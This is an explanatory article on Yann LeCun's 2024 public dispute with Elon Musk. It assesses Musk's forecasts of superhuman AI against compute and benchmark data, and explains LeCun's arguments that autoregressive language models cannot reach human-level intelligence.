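# Yann LeCun's 2024 criticism of Elon Musk's predictions of superhuman AI and AI doom

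## What LeCun and Musk said to each other in May and June 2024

In the last week of May 2024, Yann LeCun and Elon Musk began a public quarrel on X, Musk's social network. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, mocked Musk for claiming that AI would soon be smarter than any human, and that it might kill everyone and ought to be paused. LeCun thought both claims were wrong, in large part because he did not believe that the language models behind the AI boom could reach human-level intelligence without new designs. Much of the quarrel, though, was about Musk's conduct as an employer, his politics and the meaning of the word "science".

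LeCun was 63 at the time. He had worked at Meta since 2013 and had been a professor at New York University since 2003. In 1989, as a researcher at Bell Labs, he co-authored a paper that, according to VentureBeat, introduced convolutional neural networks, the design behind much of modern computer vision. That work won him the 2018 Turing Award, which Brown University (2026) likens to a Nobel Prize for computer science.

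Musk, 52, ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board a few years later. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, and less than six months later, as Fortune (2023) noted, he launched his own AI company, xAI, with a team of twelve that included himself. On Sunday 26 May 2024 xAI announced it had raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion. Its only product was a chatbot called Grok. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers*, did not rank it among the leading models of the day.

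Grok, like ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. xAI hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). That term has no settled meaning, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) reported in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers disagree even about whether it means anything coherent. In his April 2024 forecast, Musk used it to mean AI "smarter than the smartest human".

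### The exchange of 27 May

The quarrel started under a job advertisement for xAI. According to HR Grapevine (2024), Igor Babuschkin, a member of the company's technical staff, had posted a link to its careers page. Musk added that people should join "if you believe in our mission of understanding the universe", which he said required rigorously pursuing the truth without regard for popularity or political correctness.

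LeCun replied with a parody, inviting people to join xAI "if you can stand a boss who" says that what they are working on will be solved next year ("no pressure"), and that it will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused ("yay, vacation for 6 months!"). He added that this boss claims to love truth but "spews crazy-ass conspiracy theories on his own social platform". Tim Higgins quoted the full reply in a Wall Street Journal article, which EMEA Tribune (2024) reposted.

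The first two jibes were based on real statements by Musk. Business Insider's *Elon Musk is being mocked by Meta's AI chief* (2024) traced one to his April forecast of AGI by the following year, which he had repeated the week before, and the other to his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI could destroy humanity. That estimate is not a claim that AI will kill everyone, but LeCun left out the odds in his joke and did so again a week later.

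Accounts differ on when the exchange began, but Monday 27 May is better supported than Sunday 26 May. VentureBeat and Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2024), date LeCun's first post to Sunday. However, the post is dated 27 May where Gizmodo (2024) embedded it, and a Business Insider story published by 22:50 Indian time that evening put both men's posts on Monday. The Sunday date may come from a difference in time zones, or from the funding news, which broke on Sunday.

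Other users soon joined in. One, who said LeCun had helped persuade him to take up machine learning, asked why he did not start his own AI company instead of sitting at Meta and telling others they were wrong. LeCun replied that he was "a scientist, not a business or product person". Musk commented that LeCun was "just following orders". The fan site Tesla Oracle, in *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist barges Elon Musk’s xAI job posting on X*, took this to mean orders from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. LeCun told Musk that he did not seem to understand how research works. When someone asked what he had against Musk, LeCun said he liked the cars, rockets, solar panels and satellite network, but disliked "his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype".

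Musk then asked, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?" LeCun pointed to more than 80 technical papers since January 2022 and asked what Musk had to show. "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!" Musk wrote. In Business Today's account (2024), LeCun retorted that Musk was now acting like his boss, and "just following orders" came after that as a comeback. Gizmodo and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024) put the remark before the question about science. The order matters little, except that the line sounds more like banter in Business Today's version. LeCun later called the exchange "holiday fun".

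Meta and xAI were also bidding for the same people. Higgins cited estimates that only a couple of hundred people in the world were qualified to work on certain pressing problems in AI, and that top candidates could command packages of $1 million or more. LeCun's advice to job-seekers was therefore convenient for Meta, though it may also have been sincere.

### Unpublished research and Tesla's cameras

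On Tuesday 28 May the argument moved to what counts as science. LeCun told another user that "if it's not published, it's definitely not science". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief* quotes Musk calling this "one of the dumbest things anyone has ever said". LeCun then argued that research becomes science when it is correct, reproducible, and available in enough detail for others to check and build on. He said that people who keep their results to themselves may be fooling themselves about their methods, and that nobody will take their work further. They would "die bitter and forgotten", or, if the work became a product, die rich but still "a bit bitter and largely forgotten".

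That last part drew the most anger. Palmer Luckey, a former Facebook executive who founded the defence company Anduril, complained of "extreme arrogance and elitism". Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, sided with LeCun and praised scientists who publish openly for less money and fame than entrepreneurs get. LeCun then retreated to the milder claim that science advances when people test, reproduce and improve each other's ideas, and that research that isn't published "in some way" will probably have no impact.

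The milder claim is much easier to defend. *Does Science Require Publication?* (2024), by the physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, repeats a distinction drawn by the science populariser Sabine Hossenfelder. "Publish" can mean placing a paper in a journal, which is useful to a career but not essential to science, or it can mean making results public, which she thought essential. In support of the second sense, the blogger pointed to alchemists, who had some real insights but wrote almost entirely in code, so they could not build on one another's discoveries. Chemistry advanced quickly once people began to write to one another as clearly as they could. The obvious counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret. The blogger suggested that it was not fully science, since the Soviet Union had to start mostly from scratch, apart from a few stolen secrets. But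 the blogger then partly took this back, because the project's scientists did write reports for one another, and a closed community can do science, only more slowly.

Terrence McGarty objected more sharply in *Does Science Demand Publication?* (2024). He pointed out that Darwin took a very long time to publish, and that retractions of European biomedical papers rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, two-thirds of them for reasons connected with misconduct. The retractions are the weaker objection, because LeCun had asked for research to be correct and reproducible as well as published. But LeCun's first, blunt version of the claim implies that Darwin's work became science only on the day his book came out, which is hard to believe.

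LeCun and Musk also had a more technical dispute. LeCun had argued that products depend on years of shared research. As an example, he wrote, "Every single driving assistance system today uses ConvNets", referring to the convolutional networks he had helped to invent. Such a network slides small filters across an image, so it can detect a learned pattern, such as an edge, anywhere in the image. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Musk answered that Tesla did not use them much any more. LeCun said he was curious how Tesla could possibly interpret camera images in real time without them.

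LeCun was probably right that Tesla's cars still used convolutional networks. According to DeepDataMiningLearning, a set of course notes, Tesla ran the images from each car's eight cameras through RegNet, a convolutional network, before other components merged the results. Some of those later components use attention, a newer technique that LLMs also rely on. So Musk's "not much" could fairly describe convolutional networks' share of the computing, even if the cars still needed LeCun's invention to process camera images. The notes are a third party's reconstruction and don't establish what Tesla was running in May 2024.

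### The post of 2 June

On Sunday 2 June, LeCun set out his opinion of Musk in a longer post, which began warmly. He wrote that he owned two Teslas, a 2015 and a 2023 Model S, and admired Musk's rockets, solar energy systems and satellites. The text embedded in Entireweb's *Elon Musk Is Feuding With Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun* (2024) shows that he also approved of Musk's positions on open source and patents, which the coverage mostly left out.

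LeCun then objected to the way Musk treated scientists and wrote that secrecy "hampers progress and discourages talents from joining the effort". He also objected to what he called Musk's "dangerous political opinions" and to the conspiracy theories. He accused Musk of "telling the public blatantly false predictions" and gave three examples: "AGI next year", "1 million robotaxis by 2020", and "AGI will kill us all, lets pause". He wrote that making such predictions was counterproductive and in some cases illegal.

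Shibu (2024), in *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*, checked the three claims against Musk's earlier statements. In April Musk had said that AGI would come "probably next year, within two years". He had promised the million robotaxis on a call with investors in 2019. In November 2023 he had told an AI safety summit that there was "some chance, above zero" that AI would kill us all.

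Only the robotaxi promise had come due by June 2024, and Tesla had not delivered a single robotaxi. That is a fair reason to doubt Musk's dates in general, but the AGI forecast still had time to run, so nobody could yet show it was false. The third item, as Musk had put it, was only that the risk was "above zero". That is not a prediction of doom, and LeCun could have refuted it only by showing that there was no risk.

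Musk first responded with a meme and a misspelling of LeCun's name, wishing that "Yan Lecan't" would stop sending him this stuff. On Monday 3 June he wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time". This was the closest he came to a substantive answer, but he did not say what LeCun had missed. Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions* (2024) also reports that Musk unfollowed LeCun that day, as Anthony Fauci, the former US government infectious-disease chief, was testifying before Congress. LeCun guessed that Musk did so because LeCun had defended Fauci, whom Musk wanted prosecuted. LeCun had also looked up Musk's record on Google Scholar and found one technical paper, a 2019 article about the brain-implant company Neuralink. It lists Musk as lead author and "Neuralink" as second author, and LeCun remarked that he was sure the scientists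 behind the collective name were very happy about it.

Most of these complaints concern Musk as a boss and a public figure: overpromising, secrecy, taking credit, and spreading conspiracy theories. Even if they are all true, they are not evidence about when AI will outdo people or whether it is dangerous.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, scored the fight 1–1. He gave LeCun a point for saying that Musk was damaging his own legacy with politics, conspiracy theories and hype, but took it away for pettiness and for suggesting that Musk would die forgotten despite his reusable rockets. He added that LeCun really ought to lose another point for starting the fight. Marcus "charitably" gave LeCun his one remaining point for an idea LeCun had only hinted at, that reaching AGI will take more basic science, while the field so far has mostly engineering and "alchemy".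 Musk got his point for recognizing that companies do science without publishing it and that products matter too.

Marcus also could not think offhand of an important recent LeCun paper that others had independently validated, and he thought Musk had missed his chance to ask whether any of the 80 papers mattered. He suspected that LeCun's job at Meta explained some of what he said. Marcus's scorecard did not cover Musk's forecast or the question of danger, but he did observe that Musk was simply building ever bigger LLMs and that Meta, despite LeCun's reservations, was mostly doing the same.

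### What became of xAI's founders

LeCun's warning about working for Musk did not look especially prescient in 2024. Higgins reported that, even before xAI's new $6 billion in funding, one rival had complained about how hard it was to compete for candidates drawn to Musk. Fortune (2024), however, was sarcastic about xAI's appeal and summed up its mission as repairing Musk's bruised ego after his break with OpenAI.

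By March 2026, all eleven of Musk's xAI co-founders were gone, including Babuschkin. The last was Ross Nordeen, whom Musk reportedly forced out. Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’* describes Nordeen losing access to the company's systems without warning and disappearing from its group chat. In June, LeCun told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure". He said that the founding team "has left, or was fired", and that Musk now found it very difficult to hire top people because of how he had treated the founders. LeCun doubted that xAI could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that it rented out its computing infrastructure because it had no other way to recover the cost.

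The departures are good evidence that LeCun had a point about Musk as a boss, but not proof, since the founders said little about why they left. The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* gives figures on both sides of whether the business failed. Musk merged xAI with SpaceX in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and the AI segment made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter. But Google alone was paying about $920 million a month to rent computing power, so at least the infrastructure was valuable.

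By then LeCun was a competitor of Musk's. Described in 2024 as "not a business or product person", he had since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 on the thesis that LLMs like those xAI sells are a dead end. The Next Web called him the least disinterested person to make the criticism, but added that this did not make him wrong.

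## Musk's forecast that AI would soon be smarter than any human

LeCun's jibe about "AGI next year" referred to an interview that Musk gave on X on 8 April 2024 to Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is one of Tesla's largest shareholders. NBIM's *Elon Musk* (2024), the fund's page for the episode, confirms the date.

Musk gave his forecast twice within a few minutes. He first guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025, as quoted in Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Tangen then asked about AGI, and Musk said it would probably come "next year, within two years", according to BusinessLIVE's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025*. So the latest date he gave was April 2026.

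He also predicted that AI would overtake all of humanity in about five years, but his two versions of this prediction differ more. In the first, the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans, a phrase Marcus said he did not understand. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years* quotes the second, in which AI would be smarter than all humans working together with the help of computers. Musk did not explain how he got from an amount of computing to an ability to solve problems, which is a different thing.

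In May, Logan Kilpatrick, head of product at Google AI Studio, asked Musk how long it would be until AGI. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), Musk answered "Next year", omitting the "probably" he had used earlier.

### The argument from computing power

Musk based his forecast on growth rates. He told Tangen that the computers coming online for AI were increasing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months. He said software was also improving, and many of the smartest people, including former physicists, were moving into the field. Better software gets more out of each computer, so the two kinds of growth multiply.

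Musk also named limits that could slow AI's progress. In the machine transcript on Spreaker, a podcast hosting site, he says that chips were the constraint in 2023, that the shortage was shifting to voltage transformers in 2024, and that electricity would be the limit within one to three years. He expected text to run short too, because all the books ever written would fit, compressed, on one hard drive. Laboratories would then need synthetic data or real-world video, and he thought Tesla had more of the video than anyone. LeCun's three-word version of the forecast includes none of these limits.

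Tenfold growth alone doesn't show when AI will surpass the smartest human. To put the date at the end of 2025, Musk also needed an estimate of how much computing it takes to match that person, and he didn't offer one. He had begun to compare digital computing with the computing done by human brains when the connection failed, and the interview moved on.

In November 2023, Fortune reported, Musk said that AI was growing "in capability by perhaps five or tenfold per year". His later premise about hardware is easier to check, because researchers can count chips but have no agreed unit for capability.

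Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is a fair test because Musk was also talking about new capacity, the computers "coming online". At Epoch's rate, quarterly additions grew about fivefold over the 21 months from the interview to the end of 2025. Tenfold growth a year would have multiplied them by about 56, and tenfold growth every nine months by more than 200.

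Musk was speaking just after the sixfold year, which makes his impression easier to understand, but even that year fell well short of his minimum. Other measures are somewhat more favourable to him, but none is close to tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, Musk's own data centre, Colossus 1, doubled from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 200,000 between September 2024 and February 2025, a pace of about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a 4.6-fold rise in a year for capacity to run AI agents, which benefits especially from newer chips.

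Musk was partly right about the limits. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and memory held back AI chip production in 2025, so chip supply still mattered. In a 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, he still warned that the industry was about to learn how hard it is to build power plants.

Better algorithms made up part of the shortfall in hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given level of performance needs only a sixth of the computing a year later. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in hardware, that gives about fifteenfold growth a year in effective computing power. This figure is rough, since much of the world's new capacity goes to uses other than training the best models. It is also only a quarter of the sixtyfold growth that Musk's premises imply, because he assumed tenfold growth before any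 software gains. Still, fifteenfold growth is very fast, and someone who looked only at the chip figures would have badly underestimated progress.

The price of using a model suggests the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But that range is too wide to support a forecast, and it describes how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, which may differ from how quickly new ones appear.

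Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for Musk's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Musk was right to include software in his argument, but he probably gave it too little weight relative to computing power.

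### Has the prediction only moved?

Musk had made similar forecasts for years. In July 2020, he told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, in an interview reprinted in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*. In 2022, he tweeted that he expected AGI in 2029, which prompted Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) to challenge him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. By November 2023, he thought AGI was less than three years away, according to New York Times text archived by News Sniffer. His examples of what such an AI could do, according to Western Standard, were writing a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, discovering new physics or inventing new technology.

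Musk kept making forecasts after the quarrel with LeCun. Mind Matters quotes Marcus on an October 2024 appearance in which Musk extrapolated that AI would be 10,000 times better in four years, again a tenfold improvement each year. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* covers a staff meeting in December 2025, and NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* covers his appearance at Davos the following month. The latest forecast in the table is a post on X.

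| Date made | What AI would be | Date predicted | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | "Vastly smarter than humans" | Before mid-2025 | Under 5 years |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | About 7 years |
| November 2023 | AGI | Before late 2026 | Under 3 years |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | About 21 months |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 | 7 to 19 months |
| October 2024 | Able to do anything any human can | "Possibly" by late 2025 or 2026 | 1 to 2 years |
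| December 2025 | AGI, built by xAI | Perhaps 2026 | About a year |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months |
| 31 August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argued that the August 2026 forecast was essentially the one from April 2024 with the date quietly pushed back from 2025 to 2027. The dates support him, since the target moved by 24 months in the nearly 29 months between the two statements. The forecast about humanity as a whole has slipped even more steadily. Musk put that milestone about five years away in April 2024, five years away at Davos, and "within five years" in July 2026, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

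The earlier forecasts don't fit the charge so well. In 2022 Musk gave 2029 as the date, then moved it forward to 2026 and later to 2025. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted the change at the time and added that Musk was then trying to raise billions for xAI. Marcus suspects that such forecasts are meant to lift share prices. If so, there is reason to distrust them, though they could still be true.

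Musk's wording has also changed. The August 2026 post covers only "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)", which Free Press Journal noted leaves out manufacturing and manual labour. But it is more demanding than "smarter" because it requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task. Musk also worded it more confidently. In April 2024 he offered a guess, and at Davos, according to the World Economic Forum, he said "we might have" such AI by the end of the year. In August he said AI "will" be able to do all of this.

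### The bets

Marcus has repeatedly tried to get Musk to bet on these dates. In 2022 he offered to bet $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and Wadhwa and others raised the stake to $500,000. To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass at least three of five tests: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not respond to the offer.

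After the Tangen interview, Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not surpass the smartest humans by the end of 2025, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's representatives about the bet but got no reply. Marcus offered $1 million again over the August 2026 forecast, and that offer also got no reply.

Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believed. Marcus wrote that he would not have taken the 2024 bet in Musk's place. He understood Musk to mean that AI would do any intellectual work any human could do, so Musk would have lost if there were a single counterexample. Musk was also so rich that he had little to gain from a million dollars. But he would have lost the bet, at least if Marcus understood the forecast correctly.

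### What "smarter than any human" could mean

If "smarter than any human" means better than every human in some fields, the forecast was true before Musk made it. As Marcus pointed out, computers have been "smarter" than people in certain ways for decades. The forecast is interesting only if it refers to fields that people regard as the height of human thought, such as research mathematics. AI had not met that standard by the end of 2025, but it very probably had by December 2026.

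The main evidence comes from the last few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

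The proof shows what AI can achieve at its best, on perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But in a quote in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the proof does not show what Claude would have done alone. A single result also does not show how broad AI's abilities are.

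A count by the LessWrong writer djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), gives some evidence of AI's breadth within mathematics. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems, 32 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year saw four. The count ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which is only a rough guide to their difficulty or importance. It also leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as inventing theories and deciding which questions are worth asking. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not mostly picking off conjectures that a lucky counterexample could refute.

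Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however, because a computer can check a proof. A client's opinion of a logo or a marketing video is much harder to automate. So success in mathematics does not show whether AI is better than the best humans at all digital work. Musk now predicts that level of ability for the end of 2027, and Marcus understood him to mean something close to it in 2024.

The best test of that broader claim is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, so by this measure Musk's forecast was nowhere near true two months before its deadline. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. That is a very large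 rise in about thirteen months, but Fable still fell short on more than half the projects.

The index compares AI with a competent professional, a much lower bar than the smartest human, and leaves out work that doesn't come as a self-contained project, such as running a department or keeping a client happy for years. Both limits probably make AI look closer to fulfilling Musk's forecast than it is. Even Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), which describes capabilities as advancing "scary fast", says AI that can do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

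Musk's forecast looks worse by Marcus's own standard, though that assessment may be out of date. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus set out a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten tasks, with the same deadline as Musk's latest forecast. The tasks came from Marcus's earlier lists, without the robotics. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved approximately none of them. The Riemann proof came eleven weeks later. It seems to count for at least as much as the "Nobel-caliber" discoveries he had asked for in 2024, though it does not satisfy another of his examples, a Pulitzer-worthy novel.

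On digital work, Musk was wrong about 2025 and about the outer limit of April 2026. It is harder to say how wrong he was, but the jump on the Remote Labor Index makes an error of a few years look more likely than one of decades, unless the remaining projects turn out to be much harder.

If "smarter than any human" includes physical tasks, AI had not met the forecast by the end of 2025 and still has not in December 2026. Seven of the eleven everyday tasks that Marcus listed in 2024 as beyond AI needed a body or a vehicle, including cleaning an unfamiliar house, making breakfast and looking after an elderly person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a human.

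Musk probably never meant this, since in January 2026 he was promising only that Tesla's Optimus robots would do simple factory tasks by the end of the year (Euronews, 2026). LeCun nevertheless prefers to argue this point. When Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026), that there were not even fully self-driving cars yet.

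## LeCun's case that language models will not reach human-level intelligence

LeCun was already pointing to the lack of self-driving cars in April 2023, before his May 2024 quarrel with Musk. He was discussing the proposed six-month pause with Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he had "no question" that machines would one day equal or surpass people in every domain. But if AI were anywhere near that, he said, we would have Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a human driver could.

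LeCun has said there is "absolutely no way" that today's autoregressive LLMs will ever be as intelligent as people, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that such models lacked four abilities or had them only in primitive form: understanding the physical world, remembering things persistently, reasoning and planning. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* gives his reasons at length, some of which are much better than others.

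### What people learn without reading

LeCun told Ng that LLMs learn from about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The arithmetic is right for someone reading about 260 words a minute, which is an ordinary speed. Yet a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun concluded that LLMs have a different kind of intelligence from ours.

By the time he spoke with Fridman, LeCun put the training text at 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. He compared this with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child's eyes have delivered about 10^15 bytes, fifty times as much as the text. *Highlights* cites another estimate of the nerve's capacity, about a tenth of LeCun's, which would cut the ratio to five. It adds that the real information in the signal is probably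 orders of magnitude lower.

These two comparisons don't fit together very well, because the first implies that LLMs need far too much data and the second that they have had too little of the right kind. The second also weakens the first, since a teenager has watched the world for 17 years before the first driving lesson. LeCun would agree, as he wants machines to learn mostly by observation too. But then the 20 hours of driving practice are only the last part of the training, and the fair comparison is with a machine that has also watched a great deal beforehand.

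LeCun also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things that seem clever to us, such as playing chess or solving integrals, are easy for computers, while things we take for granted are hard. For example, any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. Ng, who had once worked on dishwasher-filling robots, admitted to LeCun that he had been too optimistic.

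Robots' limitations still support LeCun's argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, reports that Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 of the humanoids practising in an "Optimus Academy" because Tesla lacks training data. However, this shortage also suggests a simpler explanation for those limitations than LeCun's. The internet supplied LLMs with vast amounts of text, but nobody had made a comparable record of what hands do. If that is the main obstacle, more data might remove it without a new architecture. And if a machine can be good at chess yet unable to load a dishwasher, its trouble with dishwashers is little evidence about its ability at mathematics.

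### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known technical argument is that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he made this argument.

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Training can reduce e, but LeCun wrote that one "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He thought a solution would require making LLMs "non auto-regressive" while keeping their fluency.

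The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists them in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption".

Some tokens are riskier than others. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors are concentrated at the 5–10% of tokens where the model makes a real decision, and that context makes the rest nearly certain. If only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer carry the 1% risk, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 61%, compared with 0.004% if every token carries it. They also propose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. That seems doubtful for a long proof or program,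 which keeps requiring new decisions. They accept part of LeCun's worry, because a model that makes a mistake at a key token tends to continue in a way consistent with it.

Correction makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that a checker inspects every step and catches some share of the errors, and that the model then tries the step again with the same 1% error rate. The chance of getting every step right becomes:

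| Steps | No errors caught | 90% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 36% |

The decline is still exponential, but each tenfold cut in uncaught errors allows an answer about ten times as long.

Often only the final answer has to be right, so a language model can make mistakes along the way. Miranda suggests modelling this as a system that moves on and off course. If it has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and a 10% chance of returning, it ends up on course about 91% of the time, however long the answer. Miranda proposes testing whether this fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but does not report results.

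There is some evidence that exploring alternatives helps. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of arithmetic puzzles, but 74% when it could explore several lines of reasoning and drop the bad ones. The Riemann proof, a far more extreme case, had 17.4 million lines in its first version. Without correction, Claude could have made only about one error per 25 million lines to have even a 50% chance of getting them all right. It did not need to be that reliable, because Lean rejects invalid steps and Claude could try again.

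The compounding-error argument applies to a model that writes its answer in one go, with nothing to check it. Few people would now use an LLM that way for long, difficult work. The argument still partly applies where checking is hard, such as in a business plan, because the model may not detect its own mistake.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun proposed a replacement for language models in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper. Its abstract, reproduced in Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, opens by asking how machines could learn "as efficiently as humans and animals". His answer centers on a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the machine's own actions.

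Such a system would work roughly as follows:

1. An encoder turns what the system observes into an abstract description of the current state.
2. The world model takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the next state.
3. A cost function gives the predicted state a number, which is lower the closer the state is to the goal.
4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, begins to carry it out, and plans again as new observations arrive.

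For long tasks, the system also has to plan at several levels. LeCun's favourite example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. He starts with the goal of getting to the airport and catching a plane, then breaks it into smaller steps, such as finding a taxi, and still smaller ones, such as standing up from his chair. Nobody could plan the whole journey as a series of muscle movements. He admitted to Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to learn these levels for itself.

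LeCun thinks that predicting raw video is the wrong way to learn a world model. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can usefully do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a model may predict that a wall will appear, but it cannot predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun said that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to get models to learn from video by predicting pixels, without success.

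His solution is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. It encodes both the part of the video it is given and the part it has to predict, and training reduces the distance between the predicted encoding and the actual one. The encoder can therefore leave out the carpet. But it can also give every video the same encoding, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. This is called collapse, and avoiding it is the main difficulty with JEPA. One remedy, in Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025), is a penalty that forces the encodings of different inputs to spread out.

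The best-known test of the idea is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran and colleagues at Meta. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of video from robot arms to teach it the effects of actions. It could then plan movements for arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This is evidence that watching first reduces the need for practice. But a million hours is more than ten times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake, so V-JEPA 2 is far less efficient than the teenager in LeCun's example.

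*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a JEPA end to end from pixels, and *LeWAM* (2026) extends the approach to modelling actions together with the world. *LeWAM* cautions that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms. JEPA has not yet had a success comparable to those of LLMs in mathematics or software.

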